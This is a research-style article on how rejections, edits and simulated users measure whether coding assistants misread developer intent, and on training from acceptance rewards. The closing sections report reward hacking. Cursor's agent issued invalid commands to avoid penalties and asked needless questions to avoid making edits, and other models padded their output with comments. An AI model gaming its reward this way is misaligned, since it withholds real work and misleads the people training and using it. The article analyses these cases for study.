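Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 30 long tasks for *SWE-JOURNEY*. They tested 13 models on the same tasks with four simulated user personalities based on SWE-chat.

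| Simulated user | Tests of new functions passed | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Software architect | 78.5% | 25.9 |
| New developer | 35.6% | 25.8 |
| Product manager | 30.5% | 7.8 |
| Non-coder | 23.0% | 13.6 |

Claude Opus 5 reached 93.6% with the architect, so it could do nearly all of the work when the user explained it well. Eleven models were also given all the requirements at once, and they scored lower that way than with the architect but higher than with the other three users. An expert who responds to the agent's work may therefore be more useful than a complete description at the start.

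The simulated users differed in how they checked the code as well as in what they left out, and a session ends when the user loses all confidence in the agent. Some of the gap between the architect and the non-coder may therefore come from sessions that ended before the agent could correct its work.

Asking more questions didn't reliably improve results. Claude Opus 5 asked for input in 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, but across all four users they passed almost the same share of tests, 52.2% and 51.5%.

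### Replaying real sessions

Two other benchmarks start from recorded conversations. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 real sessions into tasks, 48 of them from SWE-chat. A simulated user has the original developer's later messages and sends one when the new agent's work calls for it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs, with a correction score of 1.38. The score counts a hint as a fifth of an explicit correction. The weakest of the seven models, MiniMax-2.7, succeeded in 40% and scored 2.17. Models that succeeded more often tended to have lower correction scores (a correlation of −0.92).

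Field logs can't show this as clearly because each agent has different users and tasks. But the design builds in part of the relationship, since the simulated user objects when the work falls short. Corrections also include complaints about bugs, so the score doesn't measure misreadings alone.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 58 of these tasks with newer models. Its simulated user has a list of what the developer wanted and the circumstances in which they asked for it, instead of a script of messages. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each met about 65% of the developers' goals. In a ranking that also considered the number of user messages, GPT-6 Sol came first of five models when the opening request was detailed and third when it was brief. The brief and detailed requests belonged to different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the change.

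### What simulated users can't reproduce

Simulated users can write like real developers and still react to the wrong things. When people compared *SWE-Together*'s conversations with the real ones, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. Kim and colleagues had a language model look for errors in the simulated users' reactions, using 178 replays with each type of user. In 96% of its replays, the *SWE-Together* user let the agent carry on at least once where the real developer had stepped in. The *SWE-INTERACT* user asked for work the real developer had never requested in 70% of its replays, and Kim and colleagues' own simulated user did so in 52%.

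Scores also depend on which model plays the user. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 inspected the code more often and gave more detailed criticism.

The simulated user in *SWE-Together* can't edit a file or interrupt the agent while it works. It also can't see the screen, so it would have trouble noticing that a page layout looks wrong, even though prompts about user interfaces drew some of the most pushback in the Entire sessions. The simulated user in *SWE-WhatIf* reads every command and result, whereas a real developer might skim them and not notice that the agent misread the request.

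Experiments that use recorded sessions also inherit the gaps in those sessions. Kim and colleagues assume that the original developer was satisfied with anything they didn't object to, so whatever the developer silently accepted counts as part of the intent that the new agent has to meet. The sessions come from people who publish their conversations, and *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) warns that public collections of such conversations don't even represent one another.

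Most importantly, a simulated user's wishes are listed in advance. If the recorded developer never reacted to code comments, the simulated one won't react when an agent fills every file with them. It also can't look at a correctly sorted customer list and realise for the first time that the most recent buyers should be at the top.

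## How well rejections and edits measure misread intent

Researchers who withhold part of a request know exactly what the tool had to guess, but an analyst with a log of real use must infer it from the developers' reactions alone. Simple algebra shows how much the analyst can infer.

### One rejection rate, many possible answers

Let *m* be the share of suggestions that misread the developer's intent, *a* the chance that a developer rejects a misread suggestion, and *b* the chance that a developer rejects any other suggestion. Those other suggestions include good code that comes at a bad moment, but also faulty code and code that breaks a project convention. The rejection rate *r* is then

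*r* = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*

and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, where *a* is the chance that a sick person tests positive and *b* is the chance that a healthy person does.

Suppose developers reject 70% of a tool's suggestions and would reject 95% of the misread ones. The 70% is close to the rejection rates of several completion tools, but the values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative, because ordinary logs don't show them.

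| Chance of rejecting a suggestion that is not a misreading (*b*) | Share of all suggestions that are misreadings (*m*) | Share of rejected suggestions that are misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 29% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 90% |

For the middle row, *m* is (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 0.29. We can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether a tool never misreads its users or misreads them two times out of three. A rejection is strong evidence of a misreading if *b* is 0.20, but most rejections have some other cause if *b* is 0.60.

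The estimate is also sensitive to small errors when *a* and *b* are close together. If *b* is 0.65 instead of 0.60, *m* drops from 29% to 17%.

### What changes *a* and *b*

Silent acceptance lowers *a*. Suppose a tool misreads intent 29% of the time and *b* is 0.60. If developers start checking less carefully and reject only 75% of the misreadings, the rejection rate falls from 70% to 64%. The tool appears to have improved, although only the checking has got worse. A model that writes more convincing code could have the same effect.

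Habit and timing raise *b*. In Al Awad and colleagues' stored data, developers had rejected about 98% of the suggestions that the filter would have cancelled. Even if half of those suggestions misread intent and developers rejected all of that half, they must also have rejected about 96% of the other half, so *a* and *b* are almost equal at such moments.

de Moor and colleagues describe another filter, from researchers affiliated with GitHub, that could hide a quarter of generated completions, 95% of which developers would have rejected. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, a developer's past acceptance ratio strongly predicted acceptance, so *b* may also vary from person to person.

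The editor can also raise *b*. During an internal test of a new Copilot model, Microsoft's teams asked some of its most active users which improvements they wanted and which bad suggestions they had seen. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 16 people answered, and six described problems with the editor, such as suggestions that took over the Tab key, appeared while they were typing or were hard to dismiss. A developer could reject a suggestion for any of these reasons without objecting to the code.

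An analyst can leave out moments when developers reject nearly everything. Each remaining rejection is then stronger evidence of misread intent, but the findings don't cover the moments left out.

### Designs that would identify misread intent

The most direct method is to ask developers, when they accept or reject a suggestion, whether it misread their intent. Suppose they reject 700 of 1,000 suggestions and accept 300, and they say that 270 of the rejected suggestions and 15 of the accepted ones misread their intent. Then *m* is 28.5%, *a* is about 0.95 (270 / 285), and *b* is about 0.60 (430 / 715). Asking only about rejections would establish that *m* is at least 27%, but would leave *a* unknown.

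The tool would only need to ask developers about a random sample of 400 suggestions to estimate *m* to within about five percentage points. It should ask about the goal and the result separately, for example "Was this an attempt at what you wanted?" followed by "Did the code work?" But developers can't report misreadings they haven't noticed, so the 15 would probably be too low.

Two people could also independently code the reason for each rejection or edit, using the request, the suggestion and the later code, with "cannot tell" as an option. Raters often disagree about causes, as they did in Tang and colleagues' study of agent sessions, but researchers can correct for known error rates. If coders recognise 90% of misreadings and wrongly apply the label to 10% of other cases, a raw share of 30% implies a true share of (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. Researchers could estimate the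 two error rates by comparing the coders' labels with the developers' own answers for a subset of cases.

Randomizing which code the tool shows would separate the effect of the code's content from the effect of when it appears. If a model produces two readings of "sort the customers by name", the tool could show the surname version to a randomly chosen half of the developers and the first-name version to the other half. Timing and developers' habits would be the same on average in both groups, so any difference in rejection would come from the code.

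The tool could also hide some suggestions at random and record what developers write without them. This avoids comparing accepted suggestions with final code that already contains them. But a developer may write different code that does the same job, so researchers would need to compare the code's behaviour as well as its text.

Later snapshots of the code can show that some rejections and acceptances were misleading. A developer who rejects a line and then types the same line had no objection to its content, while one who accepts `first_name` and replaces it the next day may have overlooked a misreading. Waiting longer captures more of these delayed corrections, but also more edits made because the developer's goals changed. Ziegler and colleagues expected that accepted code would at some point become part of the program, and that later changes to it would then no longer be evidence about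 the suggestion.

### Comparing two versions of one tool

A change in the rejection rate can be informative even when nobody knows *a* or *b*. If both stay the same between two versions of a tool, subtracting one rejection rate from the other gives

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)(*a* − *b*)

As long as developers reject misreadings more often than other suggestions, *m* moves in the same direction as *r*. It also moves at least as far, because *a* − *b* can't be greater than 1. If the rejection rate falls from 70% to 65%, *m* has fallen by at least five percentage points, and by about 14 if *a* − *b* is 0.35.

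The two versions need comparable users and tasks, which random assignment can provide. Keeping *a* and *b* the same is harder. A new model may misread intent just as often but write fewer bugs, which lowers *b*, or it may make suggestions at different moments.

Copilot's tests show how easily the display can distort a comparison of models based on dismissals. Developers explicitly dismissed 12.2% more suggestions with a new model alone than with the previous system, but 10.1% fewer when the new model came with several changes to the editor. The second result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures tested, and the two experiments used different samples of users. But in the test that held the model fixed, a single display change cut dismissals, which leaves little doubt that the editor mattered.

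### Predicting the rest of an edit

Companies also use these reactions to train models, and an edit can be more useful than a rejection because it shows part of the code the developer wanted. Liang and colleagues tested how much of a developer's intent models could infer from a single edit. They gave each model an accepted completion, the surrounding code and the developer's first edit, and asked it to predict the final version.

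The researchers tested five large models with three worked examples in the prompt. They also trained six small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on edits from the DECODE dataset. For the real edits, they could measure only how closely a prediction resembled the developer's final code. They point out that a close match isn't definitive evidence that a model understood the developer's intent. The developer may have changed the goal, or another solution may have been just as good.

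The researchers therefore also wrote 15 short Python problems and decided the intended result of each one themselves. An answer got no points if it undid the developer's edit, some if it only kept the edit, more if it partly completed it, and the most if it completed it correctly. The maximum average score was 1.0.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.69 |
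| Qwen3-8B, trained on DECODE | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, trained on DECODE | 0.51 |

With only 15 problems, small differences between models are not meaningful. The judge was itself a Claude model, although it agreed well with a person on 25 answers. The types of error are more informative than the ranking. In 71% of the large models' errors, the model undid the developer's edit and returned to something closer to the original completion.

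In one problem, the developer has typed a `#` to begin a comment in a loop that compares numbers with one another. The expected answer is a finished comment explaining that the loop shouldn't compare a number with itself. DeepSeek-v3.2 instead removed the `#` and rewrote the loop so that it no longer needed to check for this. The new loop may be more efficient, but the developer was only writing a comment.

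The large models changed an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 1.5 for the trained small models. But in 26% of their errors, the small models changed too little, leaving the developer's unfinished edit exactly as it was.

Training helped least with changes to what the program does. On the 15 problems, it raised text similarity (on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.3 for customisation and quality improvements, but only 0.07 for functional changes. Liang and colleagues suggest that functional changes require a deeper understanding of the code. Another possible reason is that many functional edits in DECODE are the developer's next step, which the first edit may not reveal.

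### Three ways to learn from an edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to turn an edit into a training signal. Suppose the developer at the online shop changes `first_name` to `last_name`:

- As a *target*, the edit teaches the model to write the version with `last_name`. This works badly if the developer fixed only part of the code, because the model also learns to copy the remaining faults.
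- As a *preference*, it teaches the model only that the edited version is better than the original. The edited version can still be far from ideal.
- As a *cost*, it teaches the model to avoid code that needs large edits. The cost here is tiny, although the list was in the wrong order.

Misra and colleagues prove that each method's strengths depend on the users and the data. They then train several models in different ways and choose among them during use, based on how much people edit the results. This combination did best across a range of tests, but the users were simulated and the tasks didn't involve code.

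Their mathematics assumes that one fixed standard determines which responses are better in a given context. Users may make mistakes, but they are more likely to edit towards the better version than away from it. The standard isn't fixed when a developer asks for buyers to be sorted by surname, then decides to put the most recent buyers first. A model trained on that edit would learn that "sort by surname" means "sort by latest purchase".

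Deliberate corrections, such as the 400 recorded edits that Google used to improve Transform Code, are less open to this problem.

### What a reward for acceptance teaches

Accepts and rejections are far more plentiful than recorded corrections. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains its completion model on these signals using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company takes about two hours to release a new version and collect users' reactions to it.

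In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor wants it to make no suggestion otherwise, because sometimes no model could predict what the developer will do next.

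But a suggestion's chance of being accepted can differ from its chance of matching what the developer intended. In an invented example, developers reject 80% of correct suggestions that appear while they are typing fast, so such a suggestion earns an average reward of 0.20 − 0.25, or −0.05. They reject a plausible misreading only 70% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.30 − 0.25, or +0.05. Training would discourage the correct suggestion and encourage the misreading.

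Rewarding acceptance can also favour models that make fewer suggestions. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). GitHub reports similar figures in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use.

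| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | About +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | About +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | About −4% |

The April release is the best sign of improved predictions, because developers saw more suggestions and still accepted a larger share of them. The other three results could have come from hiding suggestions that developers would have rejected anyway. Hiding those suggestions helps developers, some of whom had complained to GitHub about seeing too many, but it can be done without any improvement in how well the model predicts what they want.

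*Edit Recommendation* (2026) shows the drawback of this strategy using predictions from one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which had five attempts to anticipate the edit a user would ask for. Showing only the suggestions most likely to be right raised the share that matched the user's request from 47% to 62%. But it also cut the number of suggestions by 72%, so the user would see only 37% of the matching ones, or about 17 instead of 47 for every 100 opportunities.

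A model can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting short, obvious code, as GitHub recognised with Copilot. For example, a model that only closed brackets could have most of its suggestions accepted without having to infer the program's purpose.

### How companies adjust the reward

One remedy is to add a measure that falls when the model makes few or very short suggestions. *Mellum* (2025), a report on JetBrains' completion models, pairs the acceptance rate with the share of all code in the editor that developers wrote using completion. A model that rarely suggests anything can have a high acceptance rate, but this share will be low. GitHub's count of retained characters similarly penalises very short suggestions.

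Rewarding length can lead a model to pad its output. According to GitHub, an early version of a completion model learned to produce longer suggestions by adding too many comments, and the company had to penalise unnecessary ones. The team behind Copilot's unified model tried a bonus for responses with several edits, but removed it after the model added meaningless changes such as trivial comments.

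Another approach is to base the reward on a judgement of the code instead of the developer's reaction. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), academic work on code completion mostly does this by comparing a suggestion with existing code. This removes the effects of timing and habit, but it treats one existing solution as the standard.

Another language model grades each suggestion from Copilot's unified model on 14 criteria, including whether it is correct, necessary and in line with the developer's intent. The team compared these grades with recorded acceptances and rejections and revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds. On the same examples used for the revisions, the revised grader failed 8.4% fewer suggestions with good outcomes and passed 1.1% fewer with bad outcomes.

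The grader judges the code in its context, so some of the noise from bad timing should average out. The error from silent acceptance is harder to remove. If developers regularly overlook a certain kind of misreading, the records will show many acceptances of it, and a grader trained to match them will learn to approve it.

Training data can also teach a model when to leave code alone. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which contain almost no examples of when to do this and omit the unfinished and abandoned edits that developers make along the way. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model, so GitHub recorded real editing sessions instead. In the first training stage of the later unified model, 45% of the examples called for no edit.

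### Training agents on reactions

Cursor applies the same idea to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that turns users' reactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In a test, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest and were published without margins of error. Both measures would also improve if users overlooked more misreadings of their requests.

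The agent also learned to avoid penalties by deliberately issuing an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

Later, the agent learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

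Cursor argues that real users make such tricks easier to detect, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But the reward may not capture everything users want, because people trying to get work done will notice when an agent stops editing and may not notice when a customer list is in the wrong order. It is also unclear why an agent asks a question such as "First name or surname?". It may have recognised an ambiguous request, or it may have learned that questions are safer than edits. To tell these explanations apart, Cursor would have to check whether the agent asks more often when requests are ambiguous.
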